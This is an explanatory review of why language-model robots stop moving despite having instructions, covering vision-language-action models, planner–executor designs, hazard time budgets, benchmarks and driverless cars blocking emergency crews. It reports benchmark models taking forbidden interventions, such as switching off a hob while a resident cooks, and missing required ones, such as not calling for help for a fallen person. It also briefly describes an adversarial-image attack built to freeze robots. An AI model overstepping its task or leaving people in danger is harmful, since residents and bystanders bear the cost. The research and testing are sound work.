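# Robots that understand an instruction but stop moving: causes, dangers and safeguards

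## How a language-model robot turns an instruction into movement

Many robots now take instructions in ordinary language. When a person types "Pick up the carrot", a neural network combines those words with the view from a camera, and an arm reaches out and lifts the carrot. Sometimes the arm doesn't move, or stops halfway, even though the carrot is in plain view and the motors have power. These stops can be a nuisance or a danger. Engineers have traced them to the recordings a robot learned from, slow computation, interference with its cameras, and the software that connects the language model to the motors.

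The carrot example comes from *FreezeVLA* (2025), by Wang, Li and colleagues, which studies camera images that an attacker has altered to make a robot stop. In its illustration, the arm obeys the instruction when the image is untouched but stays still when the image is altered, even though the instruction is the same. The phrase about a disconnected mind comes from the paper's statement that the attack "effectively disconnects the robot's digital mind from its physical actions", which is a figure of speech. The experiments, all in simulation, counted how often an altered image brought a model to persistent inaction. This count cannot establish whether a correct goal survived inside the network. To see which parts could become disconnected, one has to follow the instruction through the machine.

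### One network from camera to arm

The arm in that illustration runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. A VLA is one kind of policy, a learned rule that maps what a robot senses, and usually an instruction, to its next movements. To make a VLA, developers start with a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. The design is in current use, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest VLA, from November 2026.

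The steps from instruction to movement are easiest to follow in *OpenVLA* (2024), which describes an early open model. An encoder cuts the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network, the projector, converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model receives the patches and the instruction as a single sequence and continues it much as a chatbot continues a conversation, but its vocabulary includes action tokens, each of which stands for a narrow range of movement.

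Seven numbers describe each movement: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. For each number, the developers took the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training recordings and divided it into 256 equal bins. If the sideways steps in the recordings ranged from −2 to +2 centimetres, each bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres, and a bin in the middle would stand for no sideways motion. The model assigns this bin a probability, as it does every other bin. If the near-zero bin is the most probable for all six position and rotation numbers, the arm receives a valid command to stay still.

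The review *Physical AI* (2026) sets this discrete route beside a continuous one, in which a separate part of the model generates real-valued movements directly, and names π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, as the reference design. *π0* (2024) gives the procedure. A vision-language backbone of 3 billion parameters processes the images and the words. A smaller network of 300 million parameters, the action expert, draws on the backbone's internal activity and produces 50 successive movements at once. It starts from random numbers and corrects them in ten steps:

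A(τ + 0.1) = A(τ) + 0.1 · v(A(τ), o)

Here A is the whole series of movements, o is the robot's current observation, including the instruction, v is the direction of correction the network has learned, and τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement). This technique is called flow matching. It has no token for rest, but producing 50 joint positions that are all close to the current one has the same effect.

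### Chunks, control rate and proprioception

Such a series is an action chunk, a short run of movements that the model produces all at once and the robot carries out before the model runs again. How long a chunk lasts depends on the control rate, the number of commands the robot accepts per second. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a chunk holds 20 actions and the simulated robot takes 20 a second, so one chunk lasts one second. Robots often discard the end of a chunk. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) computes 50 steps but executes only 15 or 25, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on its 50 Hz robots and 0.75 or 1.25 seconds on a heavier pair of arms that runs at 20 Hz. OpenVLA, which does not use chunks, produces about six single movements a second on one graphics card.

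In these systems, a chunk that keeps the robot still lasts little more than a second before the model receives new inputs. A freeze continues only if the model keeps producing such chunks, and its inputs make this more likely. Besides images, many VLAs receive proprioception, the robot's own measurement of its joint positions and gripper state. If neither the arm nor the scene has moved, the next images and joint readings nearly repeat the last ones, and similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. Wang and colleagues point out that a robot that stays still also keeps the same camera viewpoint, so an altered image that stops it remains effective. A flow-matching model can still break the repetition because it starts each chunk from fresh noise. π0.7 can also receive up to six frames per camera, taken a second apart, in which a lack of progress would at least be visible.

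The last stretch is conventional engineering. When the model's output is a position for the hand, software works out the joint angles that put the hand there, a calculation known as inverse kinematics. A PD controller then drives each joint toward its target with an effort of roughly

effort = Kp · (target − measured position) − Kd · speed

where Kp and Kd are constants that the engineers tune. The controller pushes harder the further the joint is from its target, and it brakes as the joint speeds up. Ai and colleagues use both. When target and measured position coincide, the pushing term is zero and the joint holds still. An arm that has frozen in this way has power and is following its orders.

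### A planner with a separate executor

Large vision-language models can handle more tasks than small movement policies, but they run more slowly. *Helix*, an announcement by the humanoid robot maker Figure, presents a divided model as the answer to this trade-off. In a robot of this type, a large model called the planner decides what to do, and a smaller model or controller called the executor moves the joints. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers. A slow top layer interprets language and scenes, a middle layer turns sensor readings into joint targets 200 times a second, and the lowest layer keeps balance and issues motor commands 1,000 times a second. A humanoid with this architecture might well stay upright and look normal while the top layer contributes nothing.

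Commercial robots often have translation software between the planner and the executor. *Lost Between Mind, Model Collaboration, and Motion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture of four parts. Perception software turns speech into text and camera images into a description of the scene. The planner, often on a remote server, receives the text, the description and a list of the robot's skills, and returns a spoken reply and a command such as turn_left or walk(distance=1). The translation layer, which the manufacturer supplies, finds the skill that matches the command. The executor then computes the path and the motor commands. When the robot's movement changes the scene, the sensors detect the change and the next round starts.

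Designs differ in what the planner passes to the executor. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes waypoints, each with a target posture, a gripper state and a duration d, and the executor fills in d small movements per waypoint. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), Google's planner gives the motor work to a complete VLA, which itself takes instructions in words. A single network can also do both jobs. The model in *π∗0.6* (2025) writes its next subtask as text, such as "pick up the coffee cup", while a dedicated set of weights produces joint angles at 50 Hz. Those weights have access to the activity in the rest of the model, but nothing guarantees that the motion matches the text.

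Huang and colleagues offer a compact notation for agreement of this sort. I_U is the intent that the user expressed, I_L is the large model's reading of it, and I_S is the small execution model's reading. In normal operation I_U = I_L = I_S. The case closest to a disconnected mind is

I_U = I_L ≠ I_S

in which the planner has understood the user correctly and the executor has taken the planner's output to mean something else. Huang and colleagues study robots that move unasked, but I_S can just as well be "do nothing", and then the formula describes a robot that has the right plan and stands still. The notation concerns readings of an instruction, so a command that arrives late or a motor that fails can leave a robot motionless with all three in agreement. And a single VLA such as OpenVLA has no separate I_L to inspect, since the only thing that comes out of it is the movement.

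### Where the chain can break

A model can output a command to stay still, or it can stop generating before it has produced anything to execute. Wang and colleagues describe both forms. OpenVLA has a "do nothing" token, while SpatialVLA, another open model, and π0 mark the end of a series of actions with an end-of-output token, which can come too soon. (This is presumably a variant of π0 that writes tokens, because the original, which uses flow matching, always outputs 50 movements.) In the planner of Xie and colleagues, a waypoint with d = 0 ends the plan. An improved version of that planner was tested in 2,172 situations, of which 270 were true endings. It wrote d = 0 in 164 of the true endings and in 30 of the other situations. Their robot requests a new plan after each segment of movement, so a false ending may not leave it stuck, but a system that waited for a new instruction would stop.

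Tiny movements are harder to recognise. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports tests of several policies on a low-cost arm, and in many runs the arm barely left its starting pose. The arm was following commands that stayed near that pose, though the failure could be mistaken for a hardware fault. The commands had a median excursion of 6° for Diffusion Policy, which generates movements from noise without a language model, and 7° for SmolVLA, a small VLA.

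Correct output can also arrive late. Latency is the time between taking a camera image and carrying out the movement computed from it. A robot that finishes one chunk of movements before the next arrives has to wait, as the robot arms in Xie and colleagues' study did for most of the running time with the slower planner.

A command may get lost or change its meaning in the translation layer. For example, if the planner outputs grasp(carrot) but the manufacturer's table contains only pick_up(object), the robot does either nothing or something else, depending on how the software handles a missing entry. Either way, it may already have announced that it is picking up the carrot.

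The hardware can also prevent the intended movement. *ActionGround* (2026) points out that a VLA can output actions that the robot's dynamics "will resist, distort, or refuse". Its examples are wrong movements: grippers that close too early and placements that overshoot. A jammed joint or a motor without power would prevent movement instead.

To someone standing beside the robot several of these look alike, and often only the record of commands separates them.

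| Break | What an observer sees | What the record of commands contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs "no movement" or ends its output early | Robot holds its pose, as if on standby or finished | Zero movement, or an empty output |
| Model outputs tiny movements | Arm trembles or creeps around one pose | Non-zero commands that stay close to the current pose |
| Output arrives late | Pauses between bursts of motion, or a reach toward where the object used to be | Sound commands with gaps between them |
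| Translation layer drops or changes the command | Robot announces the right action, then stands still or does another | A correct plan, then no skill or the wrong one |
| Hardware does not obey | Robot holds still, strains or moves only partly | Sound commands that the measured joint positions do not follow |

### Which standstills count as freezes

A halt is any standstill, intended or not. A freeze is narrower and means that the robot makes no useful movement although it has an instruction it should be carrying out. An arm that is trembling can therefore still be frozen. A stall is a freeze partway through a task, in which progress ends even if small movements continue. A failure to start is a freeze at the beginning, in which the robot never leaves its starting position.

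Whether a slow start counts as a failure depends partly on how long the observer waits. In the runs of *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* where SmolVLA started, it took a median of 3.6 seconds to complete its first 20° of movement. One start in ten came after 16 seconds, and an observer who stopped waiting at ten seconds would have counted those runs as failures.

Designers intend many halts. Hansen and Xu report that Google's planner halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear, which is a commanded stop. A refusal also leaves the robot still. In Huang and colleagues' sample instructions, the planner must return None as its command when a request is ambiguous, unsupported or unsafe. The robot's stillness then matches the planner's command, and the spoken reply can explain it. A wrong movement, such as reaching for the pepper beside the carrot, is not a freeze,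 even if the same fault in the translation layer could have caused either.

A robot should also stay still when nobody has given it a task, but VLAs do not reliably do so. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) describes a remedy that requests two chunks for the same camera view, one with the instruction and one with an empty instruction. If the two differ by more than a set threshold, the robot proceeds. Otherwise, the arm holds still for the whole episode. If the threshold is too high, a genuine instruction may not change the model's output enough to exceed it, and the safeguard would then cause a failure to start.

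## When standing still causes harm

The safeguard that keeps an arm still for a whole episode assumes that a robot does no damage if it stays still when in doubt. This assumption is common in robotics, and there are good reasons for it. An arm of mass m moving at speed v can transfer its kinetic energy, ½mv², to whatever it hits, and this energy is zero when the arm is still. Stopping also gives people time to inspect the robot and the record of its commands. Road law relies on the same idea. Texas requires companies to state that their driverless cars can reach a "minimal risk condition" if the driving system fails, according to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. In practice, this usually means a controlled stop.

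Halting removes the danger of the robot's own motion, but other dangers continue, and the robot's weight, grip and position stay the same. Whether a halt is harmless depends on what happens around the robot while it is stopped.

### When the robot has to act or let go

Sometimes a robot has to intervene to prevent harm, for example by catching a falling object, braking a trolley rolling toward the stairs, holding up a patient who starts to slip, or warning someone about a smoking pan. If it freezes, the outcome is at best the same as if no robot were there. It may be worse, because people who rely on a robot may stop watching for danger themselves.

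At other times a person has already seen the danger and tells the robot what to do. A frozen robot complies with "stop", but "let go" and "back off" require movement. In one hypothetical case, a factory gripper has closed on a worker's sleeve. In another, a robot in an operating theatre is holding tissue aside when the surgeon sees bleeding and calls for its release. An arm under a PD controller also resists anyone who tries to move it by hand. With a Kp of 200 newton-metres per radian, a worker who forces a joint 0.1 radians (about 6°) off target meets a torque of 20 newton-metres. At the end of a half-metre arm, that is 40 newtons of force, roughly the weight of four litres of water.

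Talking to a frozen robot is also an unreliable way to get it moving. A new instruction passes through the same planner, translation layer and executor as the original, so the fault that caused the freeze may block it too. Even a working VLA doesn't respond to new instructions while it executes an action chunk. A stop button bypasses the model, but it can't make the robot move, and a humanoid that loses power can fall on somebody.

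### The time budget

A robot can prevent harm only if

t_detect + t_decide + t_move < t_harm

When a hazard arises, the sensors take time to register it (t_detect), the model takes time to choose a response (t_decide), and the robot takes time to carry it out (t_move). The time from the start of the hazard to the damage is t_harm. The slack is t_harm minus the sum of the other three times, and a robot can freeze for that long without changing the outcome.

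For a mug that falls from a table 0.9 metres high, t_harm follows from the law of free fall:

t_harm = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 0.9 / 9.81) ≈ 0.43 seconds

*Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAgent, a system that watches a scene and decides when to step in. It receives a new observation every 0.2 seconds. In a separate speed test, its decision model took a median of 0.147 seconds on one graphics card, not counting image preparation. If the mug slips just after one observation, 0.35 seconds can pass before the system decides, and by then the mug has fallen 59 centimetres. In the 0.08 seconds left before the mug lands, an arm that starts from rest and accelerates at 10 m/s² covers about 3 centimetres, so the hand would have to be under the mug already. A robot that carries out one-second chunks, like the simulated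 one in *RoboQuest*, could finish its current chunk after the mug has hit the floor.

A bystander cannot help by instructing the robot either, because the mug would land before they finished saying "catch it". Someone with a hand beside the mug might catch it, but not if they first wait to see whether the robot will.

A pan of oil on a hob is a much slower hazard. ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HomeLoop*, simulated one in a house where a robot works alongside networked sensors and appliances. While the burner is on, the pan's temperature T follows

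T(t) = T_end − (T_end − T_alarm) · e^(−t/250)

where t is the number of seconds since the smoke alarm, T_alarm is the temperature at that moment and T_end is the temperature the contents would eventually reach. With the benchmark's settings the oil ignites 170 seconds after the alarm, when the pan has closed about half of the remaining gap. The deadline is strict, because in the simulation a pan that has caught fire keeps burning even with the burner off.

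The same benchmark includes a burst hose that releases 40 litres a minute. The robot fails if more than 60 litres escape, which gives it 90 seconds.

The models' response times can be compared with these deadlines. When hazard alarms led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to intervene, it typically took 0.5 seconds of simulated time and 5 seconds of computing to do so. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took about 25 seconds of simulated time and 89 seconds of computing. The totals in the table are approximate because each is the sum of a model's two median times.

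| Hazard | Time until harm | Slack with GPT-6 Astra (response about 5.5 s) | Slack with Qwen3.5-9B (response about 114 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug falls from a 0.9 m table | 0.43 s | None | None |
| Burst hose, 60-litre limit | 90 s | About 84 s | None |
| Oil heating on a hob, from the alarm | 170 s | About 164 s | About 56 s |

The benchmark's scores leave out computing time because the simulated house pauses while a model computes. When ElMallah and colleagues replayed the episodes with the recorded computing time added, one result changed. In a run with Qwen, more than 60 litres of water escaped before the robot shut it off. The replay kept every action the same, so it could not show how a model would have reacted to the larger hazard. They also cite an earlier experiment with simulated fires and floods, in which GPT-4 was the strongest agent when the simulation paused during its computation.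 When the hazards kept spreading during that time, it did worse on average than a policy of fixed rules.

With the pan, a person has time to step in. Someone who needs 20 seconds to reach the hob and turn it off can start as late as 150 seconds after the alarm, but they have to know that the robot isn't acting. If the robot announces that it is switching off the hob and then freezes, they may spend most of that time waiting. Supervision doesn't help with a falling mug, because protection has to come from something faster than a large model or a person, such as a simple reflex in the low-level controller or a raised edge on the table.

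### How well models time a warning

A warning needs little movement, so most of the available time goes into noticing the danger and deciding to speak. Yang and colleagues tested this with a small robot called Reachy Mini. They gave it ongoing responsibilities, such as looking out for risks, but no instruction that named the event. Such a responsibility is still an instruction, so staying silent at the critical moment can count as a freeze.

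The test had 60 cases, 20 each of guidance during an activity, warnings about emerging errors or risks, and interaction with people who might need help. Each case had a reference time at which an intervention became warranted and a list of events that had to follow, both hidden from the system. The timing error was the absolute difference between the reference time and the moment the robot began to respond:

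L = |t_trigger − t_start|

A separate completion score measured the share of required events that happened with the right content and the right person or object. The score was zero if the robot broke a prescribed sequence.

| System | Mean timing error, guidance | Mean timing error, warning | Mean timing error, interaction | Completion score, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12.56 s | 4.08 s | 11.06 s | 0.712 |
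| Gemini 3 | 5.50 s | 1.62 s | 9.15 s | 0.827 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.29 s | 21.39 s | 10.09 s | 0.326 |
| Qwen3.5VL 27B | 11.21 s | 2.35 s | 9.03 s | 0.719 |
| ProAgent | 1.28 s | 1.26 s | 1.98 s | 0.893 |

The same timing error can make a warning useless or hardly matter, depending on the hazard. GPT-6 Astra's warnings are off by about 4 seconds on average, which is more than nine times as long as the mug takes to fall but only about a fortieth of the time between the smoke alarm and the burning pan.

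GPT-6 Astra's figure of 4 seconds could include early warnings as well as late ones, because L is an absolute value. An early warning may only be a nuisance, but a late one may be worthless. With 20 cases per category, a few very large errors could also account for much of an average such as Claude Fable 5's 21 seconds.

A separate video test by Yang and colleagues does distinguish early, late and missing responses, though only for ProAgent's decision model. The test included 250 questions that asked the model to respond when a stated condition was met. It responded within two seconds of the right moment 143 times. Most of its errors were early responses (71), while 10 were late. In the other 26 cases, more than a tenth of the total, it never responded, and an average of response times would not show these failures.

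ProAgent's advantage comes partly from using two models. A small one decides several times a second whether to respond, while a larger one tracks the scene and composes a response only when needed. In another of the study's video tests, the three commercial models took between 14.6 and 19.8 seconds on average to produce their first words, compared with about 1.1 seconds for ProAgent. The longer times include network transfer and processing on remote servers, so a home robot that depends on such a service would face similar delays even if the model detected the danger immediately.

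### Intervening too much or too little

A robot that reacts to everything would rarely miss an emergency, but it would also interrupt normal cooking and call the fire brigade unnecessarily. HomeLoop tests for missed emergencies and needless reactions by giving the same alarm different causes. A smoke alarm may come from a heating pan, a burning pan, a resident who is cooking or a faulty sensor. The robot must switch off the hob for a heating or burning pan, leave it on for a resident who is cooking, and call emergency services only for a burning pan.

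ElMallah and colleagues ran six models twice on each of 20 tasks, for a total of 240 episodes. The models failed 122 of them. In 42 of the failures the model took an action the task forbade, and in 16 it omitted an intervention the task required. The remaining failures had other causes, such as an object in the wrong place or a message the model never sent.

| Model | Failed episodes (of 40) | With a forbidden intervention | With a missed intervention |
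|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 18 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 19 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29 | 12 | 2 |

Gemma, an open model from Google, is an exception to the overall pattern. It took no forbidden action in these episodes but accounted for half of all missed interventions. Its tests in the main house required 20 calls to emergency services, of which Gemma placed one, and it left the water running every time the leak was real. In an additional task with three residents, Gemma found the person who had fallen but didn't call for help. This behavior resembles that of a robot that understands the situation but fails to act, though the result can't establish what the model had concluded about the person's condition.

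Whether Gemma held back also depended on the home. In ten further homes, it took forbidden actions in 15 of 174 runs. In seven of the eight homes where the researchers tested the cooking task, it switched off the hob while the resident was cooking. A robot that seems too passive in one home may therefore act when it shouldn't in another.

The time budget also helps to judge whether a robot acted too soon. GPT-6 Astra switched off the hob about half a second after the alarm, before taking a picture, both when the pan was on fire and when a resident was cooking. It recognised the cook about 15 seconds later. With 170 seconds until a heating pan ignites, it could have looked first with little risk. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemma and Qwen looked before switching anything off, with median delays of about 17 to 25 seconds. Looking did not always lead to the right decision, since Sonnet still intervened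 in five of the eight episodes with a harmless or faulty alarm, and Qwen in six.

HomeLoop's scoring treats the two errors alike, since either one fails the episode. ElMallah and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences differ. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, C_miss the cost of ignoring a real one and C_false the cost of a needless intervention, then acting at once has the lower expected cost when

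p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a hazard and reacting to a false alarm are equally bad, the robot should act when the hazard is more likely real than not. If a missed fire is 99 times as bad as an interrupted meal, the robot should act once the probability of a fire exceeds 1%. A model with many false alarms and few misses might therefore be safer in the kitchen, even if it has a lower score. This calculation leaves out the option of looking first, which is often better when the hazard develops slowly.

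The missed interventions in HomeLoop are failures to decide on or carry through a response, such as an emergency call. The simulation moves the robot along computed paths and leaves out low-level motor control, so the arm itself cannot freeze. The benchmark also involved no real robots or residents.

### Driverless cars in the way of emergency crews

The best-documented cases of stopped robots obstructing people in an emergency involve driverless cars. On 1 March 2026, a gunman in Austin, Texas, killed three people and injured 15 others. A driverless Waymo car blocked the street as paramedics tried to reach the scene, and the ambulance driver had to look for another route. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within two minutes of arriving. A spokesperson for the ambulance service said there had been no "significant impact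 to patient care". Waymo employs remote staff who help its cars in unclear situations, but Muller (2026) pointed out that the officer on the street cleared the way.

Another case, in Dallas, comes closer to a robot failing to act on a spoken instruction. On 28 May 2026, according to Audacy, a gas explosion and fire destroyed much of an apartment complex and killed three people. A deputy constable found an empty Waymo car partly blocking the fire engines' route. Firehouse's *Waymo Car Blocks Dallas First Responders from Getting to Explosion* quotes him from body camera footage telling the car, "Go forward. Go!" The car did not move. He then pressed a button for support, someone unlocked the car remotely, and he drove it aside. Waymo disputes that the car was an obstruction. In a statement carried by KERA News (2026), the company said the car had been making a three-point turn and yielding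 to traffic, and that "the street remained clear".

Neither case shows that a car understood an instruction and failed to carry it out. But a person who needs a stopped vehicle to move may have to try speech, a button, remote support and finally the steering wheel, and each attempt uses some of the time available.

In July 2026 the US road safety agency, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Its examples include cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, as well as cars that drove into active emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called the inability to detect such scenes and respond properly a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the view that they are rare "edge cases". It told developers to focus their resources on the problem at once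 and announced meetings with them by the end of the month. NHTSA does not attribute any of these failures to language models, but the halts are evidence of what a stationary machine can obstruct, whatever software controls it.

Texas began to enforce new rules on the day of the Dallas explosion. Companies that carry passengers or goods in driverless vehicles now need state authorisation and must file a plan for how emergency crews should deal with the vehicle. The legislature passed the underlying law in 2025, before either case, although EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) presents the rules as following such incidents.

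Texas law gives the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) limited power over an automated vehicle that blocks the way. According to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), the department may act against a company only if a vehicle operates in a way that could cause serious bodily injury. A halt that delays an ambulance might meet this test if the delay puts a life at risk. The obstruction in Austin probably would not, because officials described it as brief and said it had no significant effect on care. An Austin fire department official wants rules that give first responders more authority to "take control" of the vehicles, according to Axios' *Texas Testbed* (2026).

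California will fine companies whose robotaxis block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). In Austin, the officer cleared the street less than two minutes after arriving, so a 30-minute limit will mostly apply to cars that remain stranded, not to short halts just when an ambulance needs to pass.

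## How much of the model's understanding reaches the motors

Someone who tells a stopped robot to move assumes that the instruction still affects how the robot chooses its movements. In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how far this is true of VLAs. Their benchmark, INT-ACT, has 50 simulated tasks in which an arm must put one object on or in another. Some tasks use objects absent from the robot's training recordings, some reword the instruction, and some add distracting items. Each model attempted every task three times in each of 24 arrangements.

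Fang and colleagues scored intention separately from success. They counted the intention as correct if the gripper came within a small radius of the right object at any moment, the grasp as correct if the gripper took hold of that object, and the task as successful if the robot completed the whole instruction.

| Model | Correct intention | Correct grasp | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, robot training on one dataset only | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
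| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| π0, fine-tuned from the released model | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base (not built on a vision-language model) | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

Magma came near the right object in 85% of attempts but completed only about a quarter of those. Fang and colleagues call this an "intention-action gap". They put most VLAs' intention scores at 80–100% in all categories, but some of their results are lower. SpatialVLA's score fell to 17.7% when both the object and its destination were unfamiliar, and no model scored above 56% when the instruction required common sense and the scene contained a distractor.

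INT-ACT's intention score can also suggest understanding only if the robot moves, as when an arm reaches the carrot and then stalls. A robot that never leaves its starting position never comes near the object, so it scores zero even if it understood the instruction.

Reaching the right object may not take much understanding either. The simplest scenes contain only the object and its destination, so an arm that always reaches for the smaller item would score well. In a harder scene, Fang and colleagues placed an orange near a carton of orange juice, and every model often moved the wrong object.

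*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), a study on a low-cost arm, found a similar pattern with different labels. It counts misread scenes and tasks as semantic failures, and unstable grasps and repetitive loops as execution failures. The VLA π0.5 had the lowest rate of semantic failures but still a relatively high rate of execution failures. Counting the two kinds of failure separately is necessary because a success rate alone can't distinguish choosing the wrong object from failing to finish with the right one, as *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) points out.

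### Stalls that end when the robot hears the next step

Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoachSI*, tested stalled robots in simulated kitchens by changing their instructions. They used two policies, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which is a VLA, and OpenWAM, a world action model that predicts how the camera view will change and generates movements to match. On tasks that need a single skill, such as opening a cabinet, the VLA succeeded in 86.2% of episodes and OpenWAM in 79.2%. On tasks that chain several skills, both policies often got stuck. In one run, the robot picked up a mug and then went 1,800 steps without completing a subgoal.

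Tao and colleagues define a stall as 320 steps in which no subgoal changes status. This definition is broader than the one used so far, because it includes failures to start and arms that keep moving without achieving anything, for example by repeatedly missing the same handle.

The researchers collected 500 stalled states from failed runs on 15 tasks. The simulator could restore each state exactly, so they could continue from it six times under each of several instructions, using matched random seeds. Under the original instruction, 97% of the continuations made no further progress in the next 320 steps.

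They then replaced the full instruction with its next unfinished step. One task asks the robot to put a croissant in a pan and then turn on the stove. If the croissant was already in the pan, the new instruction was "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." A rule that read the simulator's internal state chose the step, and nothing else changed. The robots now completed the next subgoal 4.6 times as often, a gain of 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 17.6). These two figures determine the approximate rates. If s is the rate under the original instruction, then

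4.6s − s = 10.5, so s ≈ 2.9

and naming the next step raised the rate from about 3% to about 13%. The improvement was 6.4-fold for the VLA and 4.2-fold for OpenWAM.

Two controls on 228 of the states indicate that the content of the new instruction, rather than the mere change in wording, got the stalled policies moving. Paraphrasing the full instruction raised success by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. Naming a wrong step made the robots less likely to complete the task than leaving the instruction unchanged, and naming the correct step gave 4.6 times the success of naming the wrong one.

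In the continuations that the correct step rescued, a different sentence produced the missing movement even though the network, the robot's position and the scene were unchanged. The policy therefore had the skill, and language could still trigger it, but the policy had failed to select the next step from the full instruction.

That explanation covers only a minority of cases. Even with the correct step, about 87% of the continuations failed to complete the next subgoal within 320 steps. Both policies complete single skills in roughly 80% or more of episodes, so if the missing step had been the only problem, the completion rate should have risen far above 13%. Some robots may have needed more time, since the gap between the instructions kept growing up to 640 steps. Others may have been in positions from which the skill doesn't work, or may have dropped something out of reach.

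The policies' camera images contained enough information to identify the next step. Tao and colleagues replaced the rule with a coach, the vision-language model Qwen3.8-27B, which received the images and a short list of candidate steps. On 261 of the stalled states, the coach achieved 91% of the rule's gain. Choosing from a list is easier than working out the steps, but the coach did it without robot training.

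However, when the coach chose the instruction throughout each episode, OpenWAM's overall success fell from 47.4% to 41.9%. The coach rescued 28.7% of the episodes that the policy would have failed, or about 15 in every 100 overall, by supplying the next step that the stalled policy lacked. Since total success still fell, the coach must have caused failures in about 21 of the 47 episodes that the policy would have completed alone.

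The coach was more useful for producing training data. Tao and colleagues kept the successful coached runs, replaced the step-by-step instructions with the original full instruction, and trained OpenWAM on the result. They changed only the part of the network that predicts video, not the part that produces movements. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same amount of task data from different sources. They tested all versions on 18 tasks in unfamiliar kitchens.

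| Version of OpenWAM | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 47.4% |
| Original, with the coach active throughout | 41.9% |
| Trained on more human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| Trained on its own successes | 51.9% |
| Trained on coached successes (coach used images) | 56.8% |
| Trained on coached successes (coach used simulator state) | 59.3% |

The best version also started faster, completing a first subgoal within 320 steps in 41.5% of episodes, compared with 23.9% for the original. Because the movement part of the network was frozen, the improvement must have come from better predictions of what to do next. Success was only 51.7% without the relabelling, so the policy had to learn to connect the full instruction with the whole sequence. This supports the idea that the original policy had the skills but didn't reliably work out the next step from the task. Stalls can also have other causes,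 such as pauses copied from human demonstrations.

### When the scene gives the task away

A policy can complete a task without using the instruction, so success alone doesn't show that it understood the words. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA on images alone and tested it on 24 household tasks. It succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, almost as often as the same type of model with instructions (47.8%). Most of the apparent understanding on these tasks could therefore be a habit of responding to the scene.

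Lian and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If v is the camera view, ℓ the instruction and a the movement, then

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) · p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

The term p(a | v) is the habit, or how likely the movement is in this scene when the instruction is unknown. The fraction adjusts that likelihood for the instruction. If every recording with a cabinet in view carries the instruction to open it, the image alone determines the instruction, so the fraction equals 1 and the words change nothing. If ten tasks are equally common in a scene, p(ℓ | v) is 0.1. For a movement that fits only the requested task, p(ℓ | a, v) is 1, so the words make that movement ten times as likely.

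A policy can learn to reproduce recordings of the first kind without learning what the words mean. The results on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, fit this explanation.

| Test | Images only | Images and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the first three tests, each scene goes with a single task. LIBERO Goal has ten tasks that share a scene, and the model without instructions succeeded about as often as it would have by picking one at random. The 97.4% in the other column shows that a VLA can learn to use language when its training requires it. The model without instructions also failed in almost all of its attempts in a simulator that looked different from the training recordings.

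These experiments show what a policy can do without language, but they don't show that a policy trained with language ignores it. To find out, researchers can give a finished policy the wrong instruction. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports such a test, in which the robot receives an instruction that belongs to another task and the researchers count how often it completes the scene's original task anyway. They calculate the share of success that depends on language as

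language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction

In six pairs of tasks, the robot was given the wrong instruction but could have carried it out. OpenVLA-OFT, a later variant of OpenVLA, still completed the original task in 96.0% of attempts, and its language share was 1%. The original OpenVLA completed the original task in 2.0% of attempts, and its language share was 98%. Even VLAs in the same family can differ in whether they follow instructions, so each model has to be tested.

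A robot may do what it usually does even when its network has encoded a different instruction. When the instruction named a visible object other than the usual one, all the policies examined in *Encoded but Not in Control* (Luo, 2026) still mostly picked up the usual one. Information about the requested object remained accessible inside the network but contributed only weakly to the movement. This is closer to understanding being disconnected from movement than anything in CoachSI, although the robots were moving.

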